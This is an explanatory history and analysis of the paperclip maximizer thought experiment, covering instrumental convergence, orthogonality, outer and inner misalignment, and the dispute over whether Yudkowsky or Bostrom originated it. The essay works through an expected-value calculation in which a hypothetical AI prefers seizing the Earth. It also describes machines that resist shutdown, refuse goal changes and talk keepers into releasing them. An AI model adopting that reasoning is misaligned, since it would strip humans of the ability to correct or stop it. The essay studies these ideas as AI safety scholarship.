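# The Paperclip Maximizer: Where the Thought Experiment Came From and How Its Meaning Changed

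## What the thought experiment says

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). A machine far more capable than any human has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys humanity in the process. Philosophers and AI researchers use the example to argue that a machine could be catastrophically dangerous without malice or a goal that sounds dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003, though people disagree about who thought of it first.

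In the simplest version, someone builds a very intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it makes them in the ordinary way, from steel wire. Because it plans well, it then looks for ways to make more, and finds that more steel, electricity, factories and intelligence would help. Sooner or later people get in the way, because they want the steel for other things or try to switch the machine off. It gets rid of them and continues making paperclips. In Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

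The machine has to be a *superintelligence*, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess.

### One goal and a way of counting

A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is what it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone who saves money to buy a house wants the money instrumentally. The paperclip machine's only final goal is paperclips, and steel, electricity and its owners' goodwill matter only as far as they lead to paperclips. "Wants" here describes which plans the machine picks and need not imply feeling.

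Economists and decision theorists describe an agent's choices with a *utility function*, a rule that scores each possible outcome, and the agent tries to get the highest score it can. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped write, gives the machine a score proportional to the number of clips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. If every clip lasts equally long, the trillionth adds as much to the score as the first, though people value few things this way.

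Plans have uncertain results, so the machine weighs each result by its probability and adds up:

expected clips = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × clips in that outcome)

The machine then chooses the plan with the highest total. It only has to prefer whichever considered plan it expects to produce the most clips, so it can behave this way without foreseeing everything.

### An example with numbers

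Suppose the machine runs a factory and must choose between two plans. Under the first, the factory makes ten million clips a day for a century. A co-owner of the American clip maker Noesting told the magazine Invention & Technology that the country's manufacturers made twenty million pounds of clips a year, or about nine billion clips at one gram each. The factory would make about two-fifths as many each year, and 10⁷ × 365 × 100, or about 3.7 × 10¹¹, over the century.

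Under the second plan, the machine tries to seize the planet and turn all its iron into clips. *The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland, 2017) puts iron at 31.2 percent of the Earth's mass. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so it contains about 1.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram clips. The plan has one chance in a million of succeeding, and if it fails, the machine makes no clips.

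| Plan | Chance of success | Clips if it succeeds | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory for a century | certain | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Attempt to take over the Earth | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The takeover wins by a factor of about five billion. To match it, the factory would have to run for some 500 billion years.

The result hardly depends on the details. TERC's *Investigating Standard Measures 1*, a school science lesson, gives the weight of a large clip as 1.2 grams, and using that figure reduces the Earth's yield by a sixth. Reaching the iron is a more serious difficulty, since about 86 percent of it lies in the core, according to Wang and colleagues' figures. A machine confined to the rock above the core would still do better than the factory by a factor of about 700 million. The factory is the better plan only if the chance of a successful takeover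 is below about one in five million billion.

Human deaths do not lower the machine's score, so it has no reason to avoid them. People's bodies and everything they live on also contain matter it can turn into paperclips.

### Resources, survival and an unchanged goal

Besides controlling the planet, the machine has other instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. If somebody switches it off after a year, the factory will have made under four billion clips instead of 370 billion, so the machine has a reason to prevent that. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro likewise said that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not win games while switched off.

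The machine also has a reason to protect its goal. Suppose its owners offer to reprogram it to make staples. It judges the offer by its current goal, and a future in which it makes staples contains hardly any clips. So it refuses, even if it would have enjoyed making staples afterward. Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue that a machine that starts out friendly to people will not deliberately stop being friendly. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) notes some exceptions. An agent might change its final goals to make its promises credible to others, or because storing a complicated goal takes too many resources. Neither exception offers much help to people hoping to persuade a powerful machine to stop making paperclips.

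The same reasoning applies to many goals besides making paperclips. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might overcome. He pointed out that most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it.

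In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) formalized the claim mathematically. He concluded that power is useful for most final goals, but that one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, as the machine in the story eventually does. Before then, the machine may behave unremarkably. On Bostrom's account, it would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation served its goal best, and would turn on them when it expected to gain more by destroying them. Its good behavior in the factory is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with a better chance of gaining power.

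### Could anything so clever want something so stupid?

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any final goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one does not determine its position on the other. The thesis contradicts many people's first reaction to the thought experiment, which is that a mind able to conquer the Earth would see that paperclips are not worth it.

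The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner. A machine might likewise lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truth, if there is such a thing, and still outwit everyone.

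*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and the values that determine which goals are worth pursuing. If the two develop together, an intelligent machine devoted to paperclips may never exist. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's thesis, which claims only that such a combination is possible in principle. That possibility is enough for the thought experiment, though a forecast would need much more. Bostrom also says that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice.

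### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The takeover plan wins because the goal has no upper limit. If the machine gained nothing from clips beyond a target of 3.7 × 10¹¹, the factory would be the better plan, because it is certain to reach the target and the takeover would almost surely fail. But a limit does not always make the machine safe. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be perfectly sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it may keep gathering resources to check again, as long as it gives up nothing it cares about by doing so.

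The machine also has no values besides making paperclips. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. He writes that money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The fact that something would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe.

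Those other values would have to be very strong to prevent a takeover. Suppose the machine subtracts a penalty from its score if its takeover succeeds and humanity dies. A penalty of a trillion trillion clips (10²⁴) would not deter it, because the Earth has enough material for about two thousand times as many. The penalty would have to be about as large as the number of clips the planet could yield, and larger if the machine can reach other planets. Thorstad calls this failure "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss of humanity's control over its future. He sees little reason to expect that people will build and deploy agents like that, but the thought experiment assumes one from the start.

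The machine must also be able to form the plan, improve on it and act on it in the world. An ordinary factory controller has no chance of doing this, not even one in a million, so multiplying its chance by 2 × 10²⁷ still gives zero.

Last, the machine must weight the number of clips in each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. An agent that disregarded very small chances would stay in the factory. Omohundro argued that agents in general face pressure toward this kind of consistency, because inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Tarsney, who builds his own model on the same rule, calls it a substantive assumption and is skeptical of the argument that sufficiently optimized agents must end up following the rule.

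### Where the goal came from

This form of the story doesn't need to explain where the machine's goal came from, because the calculation is the same whether an owner typed the goal in or it arose by accident. Retellings often supply an origin without noting that they have done so. In *Let's make paperclips!*, for example, the computer scientist Arun asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making as many clips as possible.

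AI developers today mostly choose a measure of success, such as a reward, and use a training process that adjusts the system until it scores well, rather than writing goals into it line by line. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two points at which this can go wrong. One is *outer misalignment*, which occurs when the goal or reward that people specify differs from what they want. For example, a company wants a profitable supply of clips, made lawfully and without hurting anyone, but it rewards its system only for the number of clips, and the system learns to pursue only that number.

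*Inner misalignment* is a failure in which training leaves the system pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a program rewarded for finding its way through mazes to a door. In every training maze the door happens to be red, so a program that seeks doors and a program that seeks red things score equally well. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second program will navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the door. A paperclip maximizer could arise in the same way, even if its makers never mentioned paperclips.

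These two answers lie behind two readings of the example, called here the *instruction reading* and the *training reading*. In the instruction reading, an AI is told to make paperclips and obeys too literally. In the training reading, an AI acquires a worthless goal that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky has said that he meant the training reading. Some writers now prefer the name *squiggle maximizer*, for an AI whose makers never intended its goal of filling space with some tiny pattern worthless to humans.

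### Why a paperclip

Any trivial goal would have served the argument. Bostrom also mentions counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the digits of pi forever. Paperclips are dull and harmless, and nobody has feelings about them. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, contrasts making paperclips with curing cancer or winning wars. Readers who hear of a machine bent on winning wars will blame the war, and those who hear of one that kills everybody to cure cancer may start to wonder whether the cure was worth something. Paperclips raise neither issue, so readers focus on the machine's single-mindedness and power. Clips are also easy to count, which makes the utility function clear to people unfamiliar with the concept.

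Choosing paperclips has a drawback. Factories make them because people order them, so a listener who hears of a machine making paperclips will naturally suppose that somebody told it to.

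## The mailing lists and the message of March 2003

The earliest known public mention of the paperclip machine is in an email Yudkowsky sent to a discussion list on 11 March 2003, though that does not establish who thought of it first. He mentioned the machine in passing, during a years-long argument among the list's subscribers about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good simply because it was intelligent.

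### The Extropians and SL4

The list belonged to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped to use science to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their leading figure was the philosopher Max More, who ran the Extropy Institute. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined "extropy", which Extropians wanted to increase, as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Intelligence comes first in that definition, and people who thought this way might easily expect good things of a very intelligent machine.

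The extropians mailing list started in 1991. According to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on LessWrong, its archive holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. Participants included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages from that month, on subjects including cloning, gun laws, the safety of soy, fighting robots and whether Yudkowsky should change his name.

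Yudkowsky had joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager. In November 1996 he wrote a letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, introducing the Extropians to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine. He complained in it that other subscribers had discussed writing to this person but none had. In February 2000 he started his own list, SL4, which eventually gathered about 21,000 messages. The name stands for "shock level four", his label for the most startling ideas about the future, and he meant the list for people who no longer found them shocking.

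### Would a clever machine be a good one?

In March 1999 Yudkowsky urged the Extropians to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He called superintelligences "Powers", a term he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge, and rated the chance that they would treat us well as "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He thought this was about ten times better than the chance of all other good outcomes combined. A subscriber named den Otter (1999), replying in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, preferred to look for a spacecraft that could take people out of harm's way.

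The gamble was based on a view about morality. Yudkowsky reasoned at the time that if some things really are valuable, a superintelligence will probably find out what they are, and that if nothing is, a world in which the machine kills everybody is no worse than this one. He therefore felt able to rule out some kinds of behavior by a superintelligence in advance. In a March 2000 message, he admitted using the word "stupid" as shorthand for the thought that "This is *stupid* and a Power wouldn't do that". He regretted the word because it sounded aggressive, and wondered whether "nonthinkable" would be better, but he did not withdraw the inference.

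In a message to SL4 in December 2004, Yudkowsky described his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) as a mistake and explained how he had come to make it. When he was growing up, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of human beings, and defending himself against it had prepared him to make the opposite error about machines.

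The change was well under way by the time *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length plan for building a machine that would benefit people, came out on 15 June 2001. In its glossary, Yudkowsky defined an "objective morality" as a set of purely factual statements that would convince any general intelligence to pursue a particular goal, and said that there was probably no such thing. Without one, a machine could know every fact and still pursue a terrible goal, so its programmers would have to make it benevolent.

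### Solving the Riemann hypothesis

*Creating Friendly AI* also contains the scenario most similar to the paperclip machine. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that was still unproved in 2001. To get computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute, and humanity dies in the process. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing this version, in slightly different words, from Minsky. He gave no date or place, so the usual credit to Minsky depends here on Yudkowsky's memory.

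Stories in which a harmless instruction ruins people were already old. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomize those who resist. Their goal concerns human beings. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a nearer ancestor of the paperclip goal because it has nothing to do with whether anyone is alive. Unlike making paperclips, the task would be finished after one proof, but that doesn't prevent the damage, which comes from the preparations.

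Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, the AI has decent final goals, which he called "supergoals", and is working on the proof only because a person asked for it. It destroys the solar system because it has not looked far enough ahead to notice the consequences for that person. He compared this mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks. He did not worry about it much, because he thought an AI able to convert the solar system could also see that doing so was unfriendly. If AIs were prone to such errors, researchers would also see plenty of small ones in the laboratory first.

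The other way is to make the proof the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky said this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the programmers' part. People who want the hypothesis settled also want somebody to be around to hear the answer, and they do not want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A programmer who gives the AI only the request leaves out these other wishes. He thought milder forms of the mistake were common among people who worried about controlling AI, because a simple fixed order looked safer to them than a goal that depends on context.

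The document also gives a less famous example of the same kind. Suppose a system's task is to work out which goals would satisfy humans the most. It could instead alter people's brains so that anything satisfied them. The result is horrible even though the programmers tried to put human wishes into the goal.

Yudkowsky also argued that when a skeptic tells the Riemann story to show that no definition of friendliness is safe, the story works only because everyone listening, including the skeptic, already knows that the machine has behaved badly. That judgment comes from complicated mental machinery. In 2001 he found this encouraging, since an AI that fully understood the machinery could make the same judgment.

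### Goals that stay put

Some Extropians thought the project hopeless. A subscriber writing as Zero Powers argued in early 2002 that nobody can impose friendliness on a superior intelligence. Our genes gave us a desire for sex, which led us to have children, but we became clever enough to invent contraception. Zero Powers thought a machine much cleverer than its makers would escape the goals they gave it in the same way.

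Yudkowsky replied in *AI: This is how we do it* on 19 February 2002 that evolution itself gave us the means to resist it. Humans evolved to argue with each other about right and wrong, and so can talk themselves into new moralities. A machine would have this ability only if someone built it in. Without it, he feared, a machine's goals would be permanently stable, even when we would find them "boring and stupid and wrong". His reason was the same one that makes the paperclip machine refuse to switch to staples.

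This reverses Yudkowsky's position of two years earlier. In 2000, he saw the stupidity of a plan as a reason to think that a superintelligence would not follow it. By 2002, he was afraid of a machine that would follow a stupid goal forever, unable to escape it. This worried him at least as much as the possibility that had worried Zero Powers, that a machine would escape from its goals.

### The message of 11 March 2003

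The email is best known from two sentences reproduced on LessWrong, which are quoted here from that site. In the first, Yudkowsky told his correspondent that he would be less disturbed if the hostile AIs he had in mind had any of "those qualities" apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the second, he added that our finding this extremely "stupid" depends on "our full moral architectures".

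"Those qualities" refers to qualities named in the message he was answering, which the LessWrong quotation does not include. Judging by his wording, someone had credited a superior AI with several admirable qualities, including intelligence. The list was probably meant as a consolation that if machines are going to replace us, they will at least be splendid. Many people feel something like this about their descendants, whom they expect to be different from themselves and perhaps better.

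Yudkowsky accepted only one item on the list, that his hostile AI would be able to calculate and plan. It would have nothing else that anyone could value. If it replaced humanity, nothing better would make up for the loss, because the future would contain only paperclips and a machine making more of them.

The remark about stupidity is a reply to the common objection that nothing so intelligent would want anything so silly. The machine plans better than we do, so only its goal can look stupid, and only to someone with a sense of what is worth having. Humans apply that sense without noticing. His 2001 thought about the skeptic's audience reappears here, but it is no longer encouraging, because this AI lacks the machinery that makes the rest of us recoil.

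The two sentences state this view without arguing for it. His February 2002 argument about why goals persist supports it only in part. It shows that a machine that began with a worthless goal would tend to keep it, but not that a machine would begin with one.

Yudkowsky applied the idea in a later SL4 exchange, in February 2004. Keith Henson, another subscriber, suggested that a paperclip machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch to plastic, or to report covers, which hold papers together better, and finally lose interest in paper altogether. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a means of holding papers together, but the machine's goal is the paperclips themselves, so it would have no reason to replace them with something that holds papers better.

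### AIXI-tl

Elsewhere in the March 2003 thread, Yudkowsky gave a mathematically defined example, AIXI-tl, a model devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky described it as superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile and nonsentient.

AIXI, the simpler version, is an ideal agent that acts in steps. At each step it does something, and then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It knows nothing about its surroundings at the start. To predict what will happen, it considers every possible computer program that would have produced its experiences so far, and trusts short programs more than long ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Assuming that it will go on choosing well afterward, the agent scores each action like this:

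score = sum over all programs that fit the past of (2^(−length in bits) × future reward the program predicts)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right. The longer one predicts nothing for the left and 10 for the right. The left button scores 1/1,024, or about 0.0010, and the right button scores 10/8,192, or about 0.0012. The agent presses the right button, although it treats the shorter program as eight times as likely to be correct.

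No computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which will ever finish. AIXI-tl limits the search to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will get. The agent ignores any program that it cannot prove never overestimates its reward, and follows the remaining one with the highest estimate. AIXI-tl could run in principle but not in practice, since the computation grows roughly as *t* × 2^*l*, and a limit of only 100 bits already allows about 10³⁰ programs.

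The model suited Yudkowsky's purpose because Hutter had specified it completely and included nothing like a conscience. The reward is a number the agent receives as input, and people are part of the environment that affects that number. If they might lower it or cut it off, the agent does better by stopping them. It is hostile in that sense, though it doesn't dislike anyone. It is also unalterable, because the formula contains no term for what the designers meant by the reward, so the agent has no way to conclude that they chose it badly. A message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, on Hutter's website, describes intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". By that standard AIXI is extremely intelligent, whatever the reward is for.

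Yudkowsky liked arguing from a formal model such as AIXI-tl because people could not change it in mid-conversation to meet his objections. In December 2002, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed on SL4 to make superintelligent machines safe by controlling the values that reinforce their learning. His dispute with Yudkowsky over this later led to Yudkowsky's example of tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that Hibbard had answered his objections by saying Yudkowsky had forgotten about an algorithm for tracing rewards back to the actions that earned them. He also described to Goertzel a scenario in which an AI gets permission to experiment with proteins by promising a better antibiotic, and a year later the solar system has been turned into computronium.

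Writers on LessWrong have since pointed out that AIXI treats the world as a program outside itself and cannot represent itself as part of that world. An agent that does not know it is running on a particular machine might fail to protect that machine, so "superhumanly effectual" may overstate how well AIXI would do in practice. This matters less for the point about morality, since understanding its own situation would not make an agent kinder.

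### Where the machine got its goal

Yudkowsky did not say in the quoted sentences how the AI came to want paperclips. "Devoted to" could describe an AI that had obeyed its owner too literally or one whose training had gone wrong. He mentioned no owner, factory or order, and a customer would not ask for an infinite number of paperclips. These omissions fit the training explanation, which he later said he had meant, but they would also be expected in a passing remark about something else.

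Yudkowsky's other writings of the period tend to support the instruction reading, or at least one in which humans chose the wrong goal. In the Riemann case somebody makes a request, and his more serious diagnosis was that programmers had made the requested task a final goal. In 2002 he wrote of goals that programmers put into the machine and might later recognize as a mistake. AIXI-tl also gets its goal by design rather than by accident, because its designer builds the pursuit of reward into the formula.

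## Bostrom's 2003 essay and the question of who came first

The next known appearance of the paperclip machine is in Bostrom's six-page essay in a 2003 volume of papers. Bostrom called the essay a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and only two of its sentences mention paperclips. Writers who credit him with the example usually mean those sentences, but many retell them with details that he added later or never wrote.

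### A machine without human motives

Bostrom begins by listing eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from other inventions. Copying one would cost almost nothing, for instance, and the last step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. He first mentions paperclips in the seventh item, which is that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives".

Bostrom gives two examples. In the first, a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to revolt, even though people are rarely willing slaves. In the second, a superintelligence's only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it resists every attempt to change that goal. People who expect a robot servant to resent its masters, or a brilliant machine to get bored with paperclips, are assuming that the machine would feel about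 its work as a human would. The passage doesn't describe any deaths or explain where the paperclip goal came from.

Chen (2014) reported this purpose fairly in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, writing that Bostrom created the example to show that we wrongly picture superintelligent machines as particularly clever "math nerds".

### A well-meaning team makes a mistake

Bostrom returns to paperclips near the end, where he asks whether people should hurry or delay building a superintelligence. The main danger he sees is that its makers fail to give it "the supergoal of philanthropy", meaning a highest goal of benefiting all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. They might fail on purpose, by building a machine that serves only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine could then end up with making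 paperclips as its top goal, and in this passage it consumes the Earth.

Bostrom then describes a subtler failure, a "false utopia", in which the machine brings about a state of affairs that we would now call desirable, and people discover too late that it has destroyed something essential to human flourishing. He follows this with his well-known warning, "We need to be careful about what we wish for from a superintelligence". Since the warning closes the paragraph, it could be meant to cover the paperclips too, but it fits them badly. In the false utopia people get what they wanted and were wrong to want it, while the programmers who ended up with a paperclip maker had wanted philanthropy.

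An earlier part of the essay also counts against the idea of a servant who takes orders too literally. Bostrom thought the makers of a superintelligence could reduce the risk from "infelicitous wording" by asking it to work out what they really meant. They could also ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. But a paperclip maximizer could understand a request perfectly and have no reason to carry it out, so the remedy works only on a machine that already cares what its makers meant. This is why Bostrom put so much weight on a superintelligence's first goal.

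The training reading has little support in the text either. Bostrom describes no training process, and his abstract leaves it to the designers to "specify its original motivations". He does not say what the big mistake was. The programmers might have written the wrong formula, or left a test goal in the finished system. His scenario has the same result as the training reading, a worthless goal that nobody asked for, but the fault lies with the people who set the goal, as in the instruction reading. Of the terms that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, outer misalignment is closer, since the fault lies in what humans specified. But those terms suit systems that learn from a reward, and Bostrom's programmers build the goal in directly.

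Later accounts tend to add a request that is missing from the essay. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026) says that in 2003 Bostrom described an AI "given a single goal", which is loose but defensible, since designers did give it one. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, goes further, saying he imagined a system "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory" before quoting the essay's words about what follows. The essay mentions "paperclip manufacturing facilities" only as what the machine turns the planet into. Bostrom wrote about an AI running a factory in his 2014 book, and the profile has probably combined the two works.

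### Why the machine would keep its goal

In this essay, Bostrom argued that an agent judges a new top goal by the one it already has, so it will normally reject the change. He used this argument to reassure people that a friendly machine would stay friendly, but it also explains why the paperclip machine would refuse to switch to staples.

Bostrom called the point "elementary." As an illustration, he wrote that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you was never really your friend, because caring about you includes wanting to go on caring.

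Bostrom claimed only that a friendly machine would not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. The argument does not rule out accidents or changes whose effects the machine fails to foresee, so friendliness lasts only if the machine is good at predicting what its own changes will do. It also allows some gambles. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to improve its own source code. Suppose a friendly machine can save a million lives as it is, and a rewrite would let it save three million but has a one-in-five chance of scrambling its goal, after which it would save nobody. The rewrite would save 2.4 million lives on average (0.8 × 3 million), so the machine accepts it. If it could make ten such rewrites in a row, each tripling the number of lives it can save, it would accept every one, and its goal would have only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving them all. A machine that expected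 its scrambled successor to kill everyone would count those deaths too and refuse the rewrite.

Bostrom also limited the argument to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative goal-structure", in which the top goal is stated explicitly and can be identified. Humans have competing drives, desires and ideals, and may have no top goal at all, so we can change in ways that our earlier selves would have disliked. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption when discussing his paperclip machine with Henson in February 2004. He said that such a machine could learn everything it needed while "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". When Henson doubted this, Yudkowsky guessed that Henson was thinking of a method such as reinforcement in neural networks, which does not cleanly separate what a system knows from how it scores outcomes.

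Bostrom thought this stability was a good reason to build superintelligences with an explicit goal structure. But the same design would keep a goal of making paperclips in place as firmly as a goal of philanthropy, a drawback Bostrom doesn't discuss in the essay. A team that followed his advice but chose the wrong goal would have built a machine that actively defended that goal. A less rigid design, perhaps one that let its makers revise the goal, would give up some protection for a good goal in return for a chance to remove a bad one. Which is better depends on how likely the makers are to get the goal right the first time.

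He doubted they would get a second attempt. The first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to block any interference. Locking it in an isolated computer with only a text connection might not help, since it could talk its keepers into letting it out. He cited Yudkowsky's *The AI Box Experiment* (2002) as "preliminary experimental evidence". In that experiment, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text conversation and persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him.

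Even so, Bostrom concluded that people should build a superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He expected that somebody would build one eventually, and he thought it could protect people from other dangers, especially weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10 percent. Building the superintelligence first gives a total risk of 20 percent, while developing nanotechnology first gives 10 percent plus 20 percent of the remaining 90, or 28 percent. This calculation assumes that the superintelligence would be no safer if it came later. If the delay let researchers halve its risk, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19 percent. Yudkowsky had made a cruder version of Bostrom's argument for haste in 1999.

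### Dating the essay

Yudkowsky's email of 11 March 2003 and the essay are only months apart, so their dates are weaker evidence of who came first than people tend to think. The fullest attempt to date the essay appeared on LessWrong in 2026, when a user posted the findings of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which they had asked to research the question. Claude reported that Bostrom presented the essay at InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. It concluded from the Internet Archive's copies of Bostrom's website that the essay was missing on 29 July and online by 5 August.

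The conference dates are right, since InterSymp's *Pre-Conference Proceedings of the Special Focus Symposium on CATALLACTICS* (2003), a volume from another part of the same conference, gives the same days and place. The link between the essay and the conference is a little less direct. Bostrom's own note gives only the volume, Smit, Wallach and Baker's *Cognitive, emotive and ethical aspects of decision making in humans and in artificial intelligence* (2003), and its publisher, the International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics. Claude used a library catalog to connect that volume with InterSymp. The match is plausible, and nothing contradicts it.

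On these dates, Yudkowsky's email came 139 days before the conference opened and 147 days before the essay is known to have been online. But Bostrom must have written the essay before he presented it. Conferences usually ask for papers months ahead, and the catallactics volume shows that at least one group at InterSymp had its papers ready in advance. To have been first, Bostrom would need to have written the paperclip sentences by early March. That is possible, but nobody has produced a dated draft.

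Bostrom's reference list dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although Yudkowsky had released it in June 2001. Bostrom most likely used the year in which he consulted the web page, so he was probably still working on the essay in 2003. If so, he could have finished it before Yudkowsky's email only in the first ten weeks or so of that year. But he could have written the paperclip sentences earlier and compiled the references last.

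Bostrom also notes that the essay on his site is a "slightly revised version" of the printed one, so an early submission date would not prove that the paperclips were in the submitted text. The two passages probably entered the text together, since the second refers back to "the earlier example". Their wording is the same on Bostrom's site and in the copy on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work. The web links in the two reference lists differ, though, so somebody has since edited at least one of the copies.

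### Searching the archives

Claude also searched the archives of the Extropians list and SL4 for paperclips before March 2003 and found none. However, it could have missed earlier messages, because it also missed a later one. It reported that SL4 first discussed the paperclip machine in June 2004, when people already treated the idea as established, but an exchange there between Yudkowsky and Henson on 15 February 2004 contains the word "paperclips" several times.

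A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong history of early ideas about AI risk, noted that the site holding the old Extropians archive had told search engines not to index it. The commenter made a searchable copy, but earlier Google searches for paperclips would have missed the whole archive. The list began in 1991, but the copied messages start in 1996. A reader of *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* said there was also a gap of about a year and a half between the old archive and its successor. That gap comes after Yudkowsky's March 2003 email, which is in the old archive, so the missing messages cannot affect the question of who was first.

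Searching mailing lists cannot turn up private emails, conversations or unpublished drafts. So the lack of an older message is some evidence that nobody had used the example on these lists, but much weaker evidence that nobody had thought of it.

### What Yudkowsky remembers

In February 2018 the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom or someone else. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, a transcript published by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he replied, "As far as I know, it's me", and then, "It could still be Bostrom." He had asked someone to search the archives of the mailing list where the idea "plausibly originated". He said that if it did originate there, he was the first to say "paperclips", which is a narrower claim than it sounds in retellings.

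He also said that the occasion was somebody's claim that we have no business standing in the way of minds smarter than ours, since whatever they create will be worthwhile. This account fits the March 2003 email well. But in 2018 he recalled warning of a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum was a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. The two sentences that people quote from the email don't mention chance or molecules.

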